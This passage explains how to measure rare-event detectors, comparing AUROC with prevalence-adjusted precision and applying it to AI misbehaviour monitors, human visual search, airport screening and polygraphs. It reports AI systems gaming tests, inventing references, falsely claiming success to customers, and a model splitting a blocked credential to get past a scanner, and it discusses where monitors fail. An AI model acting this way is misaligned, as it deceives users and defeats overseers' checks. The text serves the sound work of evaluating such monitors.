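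The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve can still rank two detectors differently when the detectors' curves cross. Davis and Goadrich gave an example with 20 flawed cases and 2,000 clean ones. The first detector has an AUROC of 0.813 and the second 0.875, but the areas under their precision-recall curves are 0.514 and 0.038. Areas of about this size arise if the first detector ranks ten flawed cases above everything else and then raises 150 false alarms for each additional one it finds, while the second raises 25 false alarms for every flawed case it finds.

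Which detector is better depends on how many alarms a reviewer has time to check. A reviewer with time for 20 would find ten flawed cases with the first detector and probably one with the second. A reviewer with time for 520 would find about 13 with the first and all 20 flawed cases with the second.

Saito and Rehmsmeier used simulations and a real example to argue for the precision-recall curve. In the example, they ran several programs on roundworm data to find the genes for microRNAs, small molecules that regulate other genes. Only 111 of the 13,555 candidates were real. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, at 0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder. But MiRFinder had about twice RNAmicro's area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.106 against 0.054. A reader could not have guessed from the AUROCs that all the programs did poorly by that measure.

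Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) replied in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that rare flaws do not inflate AUROC, since it stays the same at any prevalence. In their view, AUROC measures the detector itself, while average precision measures how it does on one particular test set. They also showed that subtracting the score of a random ranking from average precision, or dividing by it, does not remove the effect of prevalence. For people who care mainly about the highest-scoring cases, they suggest the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of, say, 10%. Arp and colleagues recommended a similar limit for network detectors. At a prevalence of 2%, however, a false-alarm rate of 10% limits precision to 17%, so the limit would have to be much lower.

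McDermott and colleagues worked out exactly how the two measures differ. Take the score $t$ of a random flawed case and set the threshold there. Let $f(t)$ be the false-alarm rate at that threshold and $a(t)$ the share of all cases that raise an alarm. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[f(t)], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(t)}{a(t)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over flawed cases. AUROC gives all false alarms equal weight. In AUPRC, dividing by $a(t)$ gives far more weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking, where few cases raise an alarm.

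Average precision can give far more weight to a swap near the top of the ranking than to one further down. Suppose a test has 20 flawed and 2,000 clean cases, with a clean case ranked first and a flawed one second. Swapping them raises average precision by 0.025. If the fifteenth flawed case ranks 1,001st, swapping it with a clean case one place above raises average precision by less than 0.000001. Either swap raises AUROC by 0.000025.

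McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare flaws are. They recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use the detector, or when misses are very harmful. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are much more harmful than misses and people will act only on the highest-scoring cases.

They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups in which flaws are common. In a simulation with two groups, flaws had a prevalence of 5% in one and 1% in the other. Choosing changes that raised AUPRC mostly improved the ranking in the 5% group, and in one version made it worse in the 1% group. A company that used AUPRC to choose a detector for all its agents might similarly choose one that works best for the agents attackers target most.

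The belief that AUPRC is always better for rare flaws seems to have spread partly through careless citation. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 making it. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The paper cited most often, by Davis and Goadrich, argued for looking at the precision-recall curve, not for ranking detectors by the area under it.

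*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) also defends AUROC, but points out that no value of it is high enough to show that a model is useful. It recommends reporting AUROC with a measure that takes into account how harmful each kind of mistake is. In its main example, doctors accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each ovarian cancer that they treat correctly. If a security team similarly accepted up to nine false alarms for each true one, the combined model would be good enough when all clean sessions are ordinary (7.5 false alarms per true one), but not on AgentDrift's own mix (12.2).

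The case for scoring detectors of hijacked agents by average precision is strongest when analysts can read only a few alarms a day. That case depends on how many alarms they can read, so it would be equally strong if attacks were common.

### Average precision at a chosen prevalence

One objection to average precision has a simple solution. An evaluator can calculate what it would be at any prevalence, provided that the hit rate and false-alarm rate at each threshold stay the same. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed this method, and Abbasi and colleagues use it under the name *prevalence-weighted* average precision. If $h_k$ and $f_k$ are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate at the $k$-th threshold, counting from the highest, and $\pi$ is the chosen prevalence, it equals

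$$\sum_k (h_k - h_{k-1})\,\frac{\pi h_k}{\pi h_k + (1-\pi) f_k}, \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

The fraction is precision from Bayes' rule, and the bracket is the rise in the hit rate at each step. In effect, the formula counts each false alarm more than once to make up for the clean cases missing from the test. Half of the cases in the AgentDrift test are flawed, so at a prevalence of 2% each false alarm counts about 49 times. The combined model's 641 true alarms and 158 false ones then give a precision of 7.6%, as before.

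You can also get the same answer by discarding flawed cases at random until the test set has the right prevalence. Siblini and colleagues compared the two methods on card-fraud data and found that the formula closely matched the average of 1,000 random samples. A single sample is much less reliable because, with 825 clean sessions, a prevalence of 2% allows only 17 of the 831 hijacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues used a single sample in an earlier version of their study, and the uncertainty interval for the combined model was about two and a half times as wide.

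| Detector on AgentDrift | AUROC | Average precision at 1% | At 2% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour model | 0.830 | 0.098 | 0.152 | 0.403 |
| Combined model | 0.879 | 0.156 | 0.232 | 0.523 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.265 | 0.382 | 0.699 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama | 0.856 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.338 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.102 |

AlignmentCheck has a higher AUROC than the behaviour model but a much lower average precision, so the two measures disagree here too. At thresholds meant to catch 80% of hijacks, AlignmentCheck does better, with a precision of 8.3% against the behaviour model's 5.4% and a similar hit rate. The behaviour model's advantage must lie nearer the top of the ranking. It would suit a team that reads only a few alarms, while AlignmentCheck would suit one that wants to find most hijacks and can read about 185 alarms per 1,000 sessions.

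Siblini and colleagues warn that the choice of prevalence can also change which detector scores best. They took four datasets in which fewer than 1% of cases were flawed and recalculated average precision as if half were. The resulting model rankings were closer to those from AUROC than to those from ordinary average precision. They advise choosing a prevalence close to the real one or, to prepare for the worst, the lowest that users expect.

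The formula corrects only for prevalence. It uses the false-alarm rates from the test set, so it will still overstate precision if the test has few hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false-alarm rate separately for each type of clean case. A team that knows roughly how many of its sessions resemble hard negatives can then use those rates to work out its own average false-alarm rate before it calculates precision.

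## Monitors for misbehaviour in language models

A language model can misbehave without any attacker. It might write insecure code without warning the user, agree with a user's mistake, or tamper with a test so that its faulty program passes. Developers look for this with a *misbehaviour monitor*, usually a second language model that reads the first one's work. The clean cases are responses and sessions in which the first model behaved as it should.

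A monitor usually receives the user's request and the model's response, and may also receive any reasoning the model wrote out and any tool calls it made. *AutoMonitor-Bench* tries two sets of instructions for the monitor. The direct instructions require it to report only whether it found misbehaviour, while the evidence instructions also require it to name the kind of misbehaviour and quote the passages that show it.

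### Misbehaving responses and their benign twins

The benchmark has 1,505 misbehaving responses, each paired with a benign response to the same task. They fall into three groups:

- *Safety and permission violations* (586 pairs) include harmful advice and insecure code.
- *Sycophancy and bias* (481 pairs) covers models that give a wrong answer because something in the request hinted at it.
- *Specification gaming* (438 pairs) covers models that exploit a loophole in the task. In one example, the request asks for academic references and mentions that nobody will check them, and the model invents some.

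The researchers built the pairs differently for each group. For insecure code, they took secure and insecure programs for the same task from an existing dataset. For sycophancy, they added a false hint to a problem, such as "I'm certain that the answer is D". They kept the problem only if the same model answered correctly without the hint and switched to the hinted answer with it. For specification gaming, they put a loophole in the request, and two reviewers had to agree that the model had exploited it.

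The 22 language models tested as monitors had miss rates from below 10% to about 70%. Monitors with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation between the two rates was only moderate (−0.54). Some monitors, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did comparatively well on both, and many did worse than others on both. The monitors therefore differ in ability as well as in how readily they raise an alarm.

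### Precision when 1% of responses are flawed

The paper tabulates exact rates for four monitors. The table below converts the rates of three of them into precision.

| Monitor | Instructions | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Precision on the test | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Direct | 15% | 36% | 70% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Evidence | 7% | 58% | 62% | 1.6% |
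| GPT-4o mini | Direct | 36% | 32% | 67% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Evidence | 25% | 50% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | Direct | 30% | 39% | 64% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Evidence | 20% | 36% | 69% | 2.2% |

If 100 of 10,000 responses were flawed, Gemini with the direct instructions would correctly flag 85 of them and wrongly flag 3,564 others. A reviewer who read only the flagged responses would find a flaw in about one in 43, compared with one in 100 responses read at random.

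Asking for evidence made Gemini and GPT-4o mini miss less misbehaviour but raise many more false alarms. A monitor told to quote suspicious passages may be more likely to find some. Qwen3-14B improved slightly on both rates, so asking for evidence doesn't always increase false alarms.

None of these three cheap models was among the monitors with the fewest false alarms. GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast had the lowest false-alarm rates, and would have higher precision than these three if their hit rates were similar.

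The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 153,581 examples from the first two groups, none of which involved specification gaming. They concluded that the training did not carry over to specification gaming, because the miss rate on gaming in code rose from 49% to 70%. But the false-alarm rate on the same tasks fell from 35% to 7%, which would raise precision at 1% prevalence from 1.5% to about 4%. On gaming in question answering, the miss rate barely changed, from 33% to 35%, while the false-alarm rate fell from 11% to 2%. Precision at 1% prevalence would rise from 6% to about 25%, so for rare misbehaviour the training clearly succeeded on question answering.

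### What pairing controls for

Pairing prevents a monitor from scoring well by judging the topic. If a monitor flagged every response about weapons, it would flag both responses in each weapons pair, so every extra hit would come with an extra false alarm. Pairing also keeps task difficulty the same for flawed and clean cases. PrimeVul does the same for code by pairing vulnerable functions with their repaired versions.

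A paired test fixes prevalence at 50%, and many of its benign responses are hard negatives because they answer requests that invited misbehaviour. Most requests in ordinary use don't invite misbehaviour, so a monitor's false-alarm rate would probably be lower there.

On the other hand, the researchers kept only tasks where they could establish a clear contrast between the two responses. This excludes borderline responses, on which monitors probably make more mistakes. These two choices push the false-alarm rate in opposite directions, and there is no way to tell from the benchmark which effect is larger.

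Some of the benign labels are also doubtful. For harmful requests, the researchers took them from an older dataset in which people had chosen the better of two answers, and the better answer can still be bad. Before training, Qwen3-4B flagged 51% of the benign answers in this part of the benchmark, and some of those flags may have been correct.

### Hidden intentions at 5% prevalence

Two other studies from 2026 recalculate their results for lower prevalence. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested whether language models can recognise *hidden intentions*, their term for covert agendas in a model's output. They defined ten categories, including covert advertising, emotional manipulation and false claims of consensus. They set up two small models to include these in half of their answers to 4,000 prompts.

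One category, called safetyism, consists of refusing or moralising about legitimate questions. GPT-4.1 caught 99% of these cases with 82% precision when half of the answers were flawed, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 22%. If 5% of the answers were flawed, precision would fall to about 19%, and at 1% it would fall to about 4%.

In that test, GPT-4.1 was told which category to look for. An auditor of a real system usually would not know the category, so Srivastav and colleagues also tried giving the monitor all ten definitions, or none. The table shows F1 on the balanced test, averaged over the categories, and the precision that the average error rates imply at 5% prevalence.

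| Monitor | Definitions given | F1 on the test | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The right one | 0.89 | 88% | 10% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten | 0.83 | 91% | 29% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 0.77 | 80% | 19% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | The right one | 0.84 | 82% | 11% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten | 0.78 | 82% | 21% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.75 | 73% | 10% | 28% |
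| o3 | The right one | 0.81 | 78% | 10% | 29% |
| o3 | All ten | 0.71 | 67% | 13% | 21% |
| o3 | None | 0.57 | 48% | 3% | 46% |

Giving a monitor all ten definitions raises its F1. But at 5% prevalence, the definitions lower the precision of all three monitors, perhaps because a harmless answer then has ten definitions it could wrongly match. The monitor with the lowest F1, o3 without definitions, has the highest precision, although it misses half of the flawed cases.

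Srivastav and colleagues also conclude that more capable models do not close the gap. They point out that GPT-5.4 has a slightly lower F1 than GPT-4.1 when neither is given definitions. This ranking depends on half of the answers being flawed. If only 5% were flawed, the same error rates would reverse the ranking, giving an F1 of about 0.40 for GPT-5.4 and 0.30 for GPT-4.1.

Some apparent false alarms may be correct. An answer labelled clean could contain a hidden intention of a kind the researchers had not tried to induce, and they acknowledge that the test can penalise a monitor for flagging it. They also say the line between helpful persuasion and manipulation is often unclear, so in real use people would disagree about which cases are clean.

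### Predicting misconduct at 8% prevalence

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can recognise misconduct before it happens. Each case is a list of steps by an AI agent, cut off before the first openly unethical one. In one example, an agent handling university admissions publishes criteria, revises the weights in a scoring rubric and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step looks legitimate, but together they are preparation for reserving places for chosen candidates. GPT-5-mini generated an ethical and an unethical version of every task.

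The benchmark's main score is F1 on equal numbers of ethical and unethical cases, but the researchers also calculated precision at a prevalence of 8%. The last column below extends their figures to a prevalence of 1%, which divides the odds that an alarm is true by 8.6.

| Monitor | Miss rate | Precision at 8% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27% | 89% | 49% |
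| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 45% | 83% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 45% | 9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% | 6% |

The researchers called a monitor informative if it missed at most 25% of unethical cases and had a precision of at least 70%. No monitor they tested met both conditions. Gemma3-27B had the highest F1 of the five on the balanced test but the lowest precision when only 8% of cases were unethical. Reasoning before answering lowered Qwen3-8B's F1 from 0.73 to 0.63 but nearly doubled its precision at that 8% rate. Reasoning raised the larger Qwen3-30B's miss rate to 52% and left its precision about the same.

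GPT-5.4's 100% means that it raised no false alarms on the test. Like ProcessBench, however, the test is too small to rule out a low false-alarm rate. If that rate were 0.3%, precision would be about 95% with 8% of cases flawed, but only 19% with 0.1% flawed.

The 8% comes from studies of chatbot conversations and is roughly the share of user requests that were malicious. It does not measure how often an agent secretly pursues a harmful goal. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges this and uses the figure as the closest available proxy. The 8% is probably far too high for agents at work, and if so, the precision figures are also too high.

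### Agents that falsely report success

An airline's AI agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the airline's database contains none. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success* and looks for it in 9,876 simulated customer-service sessions. Each session ended with a database check that established the outcome independently of the agent's account. In 616 sessions, or about 6%, the agent claimed to have completed a task that had failed.

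Advani compared language-model judges with small detectors trained on labelled sessions. In the best-known result, the detector counts words and word pairs and passes the counts to a set of decision trees. If reviewers could read 10% of sessions, this detector would find 72% of the false successes and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, would find 13%. The reported precision was 50% for the detector and 58% for the judge.

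These figures cannot all describe the same sessions. If a monitor flags 10% of sessions, its precision is its hit rate times the prevalence, divided by 0.10. The detector's figures fit a prevalence of about 7%, and the judge's about 45%. Advani tested the judges on a smaller set with nearly equal numbers of true and false successes. If 45% of sessions are flawed, a judge that flags 10% of sessions can find at most 22% of the flawed ones, even if every flag is correct.

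Converting the judge's results to a prevalence of 7% gives a fairer comparison. The judge's figures are approximate because they rely on interpolating between two published points.

| Out of 1,000 sessions, 70 of them false successes | Alarms | True alarms | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 100 | 50 | 72% | 50% |
| Best judge | 100 | About 11 | About 15% | About 11% |
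| Random choice | 100 | 7 | 10% | 7% |

The judge's hit rate hardly changes, but its precision falls from 58% to about 11%. On both measures, the detector therefore beats the judge, which does little better than picking sessions at random.

The judges may have done so badly because they relied on confident language. They rated sessions as more complete when the agent's last message contained phrases such as "successfully" or "has been processed", whether or not the task had succeeded. They also rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that lied about it. The 10% comparison leaves out sessions with an admitted failure, which were about as common as false successes. In live use, many of a judge's limited alarms would probably go to these admitted failures.

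The detector relied on labelled examples of the same kind of work, whereas the judges received only instructions. Its AUROC was 0.83 on new tasks from familiar areas, but fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline sessions and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

False successes made up about 10% of airline and retail sessions but only 0.4% of telecom sessions, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. If the detector's error rates stayed the same, its precision in telecom would be about 5%.

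### A monitor of real coding agents

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its staff use. According to figures it published in March 2026, the monitor had read tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity. The only alarms at the highest level came from tests. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, that read the whole session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. People then reviewed the more serious alarms.

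About 1,000 of the tens of millions of sessions raised a moderate alarm, which is at most about one in 10,000. If nearly all the sessions were clean, the false-alarm rate at that level can't be much above 0.01%, even if every alarm was false. No one has to label any sessions to work out this limit.

At Gemini's false-alarm rate on AutoMonitor-Bench, ten million clean sessions would produce 3.6 million false alarms. That rate is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the benchmark counts any alarm, while OpenAI's figure covers only those of moderate severity. OpenAI's sessions also include much routine work that gives little reason for suspicion. Still, the contrast shows that a benchmark's false-alarm rate can be very different from the rate in live use.

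The same number of alarms can occur with very different miss rates. Suppose 800 of OpenAI's 1,000 alarms were true. The monitor caught 80% of the sessions with moderate misbehaviour if there were 1,000 such sessions, but only 0.8% if there were 100,000.

The absence of top-level alarms is similarly hard to interpret. If there had been five severe cases, a monitor that catches half of all such cases would probably have raised at least one alarm. But a monitor that catches only 1% would have an even chance of raising none across about 70 cases. The alarms raised in tests show that the monitor can detect some severe misbehaviour, but tests cover only the kinds their designers thought of.

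OpenAI also compared the monitor with reports from employees. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently, as well as behaviour they had not reported. This is useful evidence, because a good monitor should catch misbehaviour that is obvious to users, but its strength depends on the number of reports. With five reports, a monitor with a hit rate of only 55% would have a one in twenty chance of catching them all. With 50, the hit rate would have to be about 94% for the same chance.

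Even with many reports, the comparison covers only misbehaviour that employees noticed. Employees notice when an agent deletes the wrong files, and a monitor is likely to flag it too, but both may miss an agent that quietly weakens a security check. The monitor's hit rate is therefore probably higher on reported cases than on all cases. The comparison also doesn't help to count false alarms, because a session that no employee reported may still contain misbehaviour.

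### Replayed incidents and unnecessary interruptions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a newer monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user. OpenAI had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, after the model found ways around its restrictions. In one incident, when a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so the new monitor reads the whole sequence of actions.

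OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and staff rated every miss as low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but did no harm because it timed out. Whether that miss was minor depends on whether one judges the action or its result.

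Replaying incidents tests a monitor only on situations where the model has misbehaved, so it cannot give a false-alarm rate. It also cannot give an exact hit rate, because the model may behave well the second time, in which case the monitor is right not to flag it.

The first version was deliberately cautious. OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt people less, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI published the number of pauses per 1,000 sessions and the hit rate on the same incidents, both before and after the tuning. The user's decision whether to let the model continue after a pause also provides a rough label for each alarm. But a user in a hurry may dismiss a true alarm, so counting every dismissal as a false alarm would make the monitor look worse than it is.

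### Needless refusals by safety classifiers

Some detectors block a response instead of alerting a reviewer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous content, such as help with making chemical weapons. A false alarm means someone with a harmless question gets a refusal.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. The increase was not statistically significant. In January 2026, it reported that a redesigned version had a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, or about 500 refusals per million requests.

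This method needs no labels, for the same reason that the limit on OpenAI's false-alarm rate needed none. Almost all ordinary requests are harmless, so the share that the classifiers refuse is close to the false-alarm rate, or slightly above it if some refusals are justified. But at a refusal rate of 0.05%, Anthropic would need 200,000 requests to observe about 100 refusals, which would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% either way.

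An average refusal rate over all traffic can also hide a higher rate for a small group of users. If 0.05% of all requests were refused, and all of those refusals fell on the 1% of requests that concerned biology or chemistry, 5% of the requests in those subjects would be refused. Measuring the refusal rate separately for harmless questions in those subjects would show whether this happens.

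## People searching for rare targets

Most detectors pass their alarms to a person, such as a security analyst, a conference area chair or one of curl's maintainers, who decides which ones are real. People also make mistakes, and the share of real problems they miss depends partly on how common those problems are.

When a reviewer reads only the cases a detector flags, the prevalence of flawed cases among those they read equals the detector's precision. If 2% of the alarms are true, the reviewer sees 49 clean cases for every flawed one.

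### More misses at low prevalence

*Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) describes an artificial version of baggage screening. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures of objects and reported whether each contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures had one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

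Professionals show the same effect at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months, so cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the normal workload and 12% in the session.

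Misses may be even more common for the rarest kinds of target. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Players also had less practice with the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole gap.

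### Reluctance to say yes, or stopping too soon

There are two main explanations. People may demand stronger evidence before they report a rare target, which amounts to raising their threshold. Or they may give up sooner because a long search rarely finds anything.

Psychologists test for a change of threshold by splitting performance into two numbers. If $h$ is the hit rate, $f$ the false-alarm rate, and $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

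$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(h) + z(f)].$$

$d'$ measures how well a person tells targets from everything else, and $c$ measures how reluctant the person is to say yes. Moving only the threshold changes $c$ but not $d'$. Stopping early would normally lower $d'$ too, because the person has looked at less of the picture.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much more reluctant to say yes when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and $d'$ showed no reliable change. This favours the threshold explanation. The estimated shift is probably too large, since small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, and more than half of the eligible comparisons were left out for lack of data.

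The main evidence that people stop searching early is that they say "no" faster when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker and found that people looking for one of two rare letters among 24 items looked directly at only about 16 or 17 of them before correctly answering "no".

But making people slow down does not solve the problem. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture a person had not yet viewed. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* favors the activation threshold explanation over the quitting one. Both may be partly right, and how much each contributes may depend on the task.

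### Experiments that found little or no effect

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, proposed that people miss more targets when targets are rare because they answer "no" hundreds of times in a row and start to press the key out of habit, sometimes just before they notice the target. When people could correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and others later found that people still missed many rare targets in a harder baggage search, even when they could correct themselves, so habit cannot be the whole explanation.

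*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that readers, even novices, were no more likely to miss rarer kinds of lesion than common ones. The task may have been too easy, since they made few errors overall.

The shift in threshold was about one standard deviation larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. When people classify items one at a time without feedback, the effect can reverse, so that they start to put borderline items into a category as it becomes rarer. Caruso and colleagues therefore suspect that laboratory studies with constant feedback exaggerate the effect for jobs where people seldom learn the outcome. The mammogram study suggests that the effect still occurs in such jobs.

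A reviewer who judges whether an AI model's answers are manipulative, and never learns which judgments were right, might be more at risk of the reverse effect, which is to flag harmless answers more often as real manipulation becomes rarer.

### Carrying rates over from a balanced test

Results from a balanced test can be converted accurately to a lower prevalence only if the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. People's rates change as targets become rarer, and the resulting error depends on why they change.

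Suppose a person catches 90% of flawed cases and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones on a balanced test. The person then reviews 10,000 items, of which 1% are flawed, and the hit rate falls to 70%. If the person has only raised the threshold for flagging, $d'$ stays at 2.93 and the false-alarm rate falls to 0.8%. If the person has only stopped searching early, the false-alarm rate might fall in proportion to the hit rate, to 3.9%.

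| | True alarms | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the balanced test | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Higher threshold | 70 | 30 | 81 | 46% |
| Early end to the search | 70 | 30 | 385 | 15% |

The balanced test understates misses by two thirds in both cases. With a higher threshold, it also makes precision look far worse than it is. An evaluator who checked only a reviewer's precision in live use might find it better than the test predicted, and would not notice that misses were occurring at three times the test's rate.

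The same thing can happen when people review an automatic detector's alarms. If a monitor catches 85% of misbehaviour and its reviewer recognises 70% of the true alarms, together they catch only about 60%. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, which is close to the precision of several monitors described earlier. But reading a list of alarms differs from searching a picture, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

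### Inserting known targets

One remedy is to add targets so that they are less rare. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms.

Becker and colleagues compared two ways of adding targets to a search task. Their 102 participants looked for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary trials. Some participants also got 50 trials with a known target, mixed in at random, and after each one a message showed them where the T was. Others got a burst of 50 trials, half of them with a target. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary trials by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

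But the benefit was limited to the kind of target inserted. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the inserted targets were Ts, people got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that people looked first at items that resembled the target inserted most often, which may explain this. They did not look at more items overall. The hit rate rose from 68% to 76%, mainly because people were more likely to look at the target.

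Inserting targets also takes staff time that could be used in other ways. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study of simulated screening, found that inserting targets did not improve detection over having two people read every image.

Another remedy removed the effect completely but was impractical. Researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, without asking whether a target was present. This produces an alarm on every clean case, as a detector built for the UCR archive would. When other researchers also asked people whether the item they chose was a target, the misses came back.

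### Inserted threats at airports

Airports have used inserted targets for years. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. Officers press a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows them whether it had inserted one. Airports use the results to monitor staff, and officers with low scores may have to retrain.

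Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million inserted threats that 728 officers at one European airport received over four years. They compared officers' scores on these threats with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

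The scores are useful for comparing officers, but they overstate how many real threats an officer would find. Officers caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for inserted threats. Officers may also have learned to recognise the stored images. Their scores rose over the four years, and by the end it took about twice as many inserted threats to tell good officers from weaker ones as reliably as at the start.

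Some inserted threats look artificial, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in a tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, put the share at about one in six. They showed 600 such images, with and without the threats, to 83 officers. Poor alignment made threats easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. Without that effect, the miss rate at the airport that supplied the images would rise from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

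The scores don't measure false alarms. An officer who rejected every bag would get a perfect hit rate. The system that Buser and colleagues studied did count rejected bags, but many of those broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids, so the count could not serve as a false-alarm rate. They suggest showing officers complete stored images of bags, some with a threat and some without, which would measure both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

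To find out whether inserting threats helps officers find real ones, researchers would have to compare similar checkpoints with and without inserted threats. Comparing officers' scores with covert tests can't answer that question. If the laboratory result also holds at checkpoints, the benefit will be largest for weapons that resemble those in the image library. One risk is that officers who learn that a bag contains no inserted threat will assume it contains no threat at all.

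### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records a person's heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner then infers from the recording whether the person is lying. US agencies have used polygraphs to screen employees for spies, who are presumably far rarer than one in a hundred. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculates the expected results of screening 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies.

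The calculation assumes an accuracy index (AUROC) of 0.90. The threshold can be sensitive, to catch most spies, or strict, to flag fewer loyal employees.

| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% | 84% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| No test | 0 | 0 | 10 | Undefined | 99.9% |

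At the sensitive threshold, investigators would have to investigate about 200 loyal employees for every spy. At the strict one, they would have only 41 people to investigate, but eight of the ten spies would pass. Passing the strict test would lower the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10% to 0.08%.

Even these figures almost certainly overstate the accuracy of polygraph screening. All 57 studies that the National Research Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and screening questions are vaguer. A trained spy might also know how to alter the responses that the machine records. The Council concluded that polygraph screening offers "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats, and that it isn't accurate enough to justify relying on it.

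Defenders of polygraph screening can reply that it has purposes besides catching spies. The prospect of a test may deter employees from breaking the rules, discourage unsuitable applicants and lead people to confess. The National Research Council thought the polygraph probably has some value of this kind. But the value comes from people's belief that the test works, and the same belief can lead an agency to relax its other precautions. A test that almost everyone passes may still deter people, but the agency shouldn't treat a pass as evidence of loyalty.

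Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for people who screen positive. No such test exists for spying. The report therefore advised agencies that keep the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason for further investigation.

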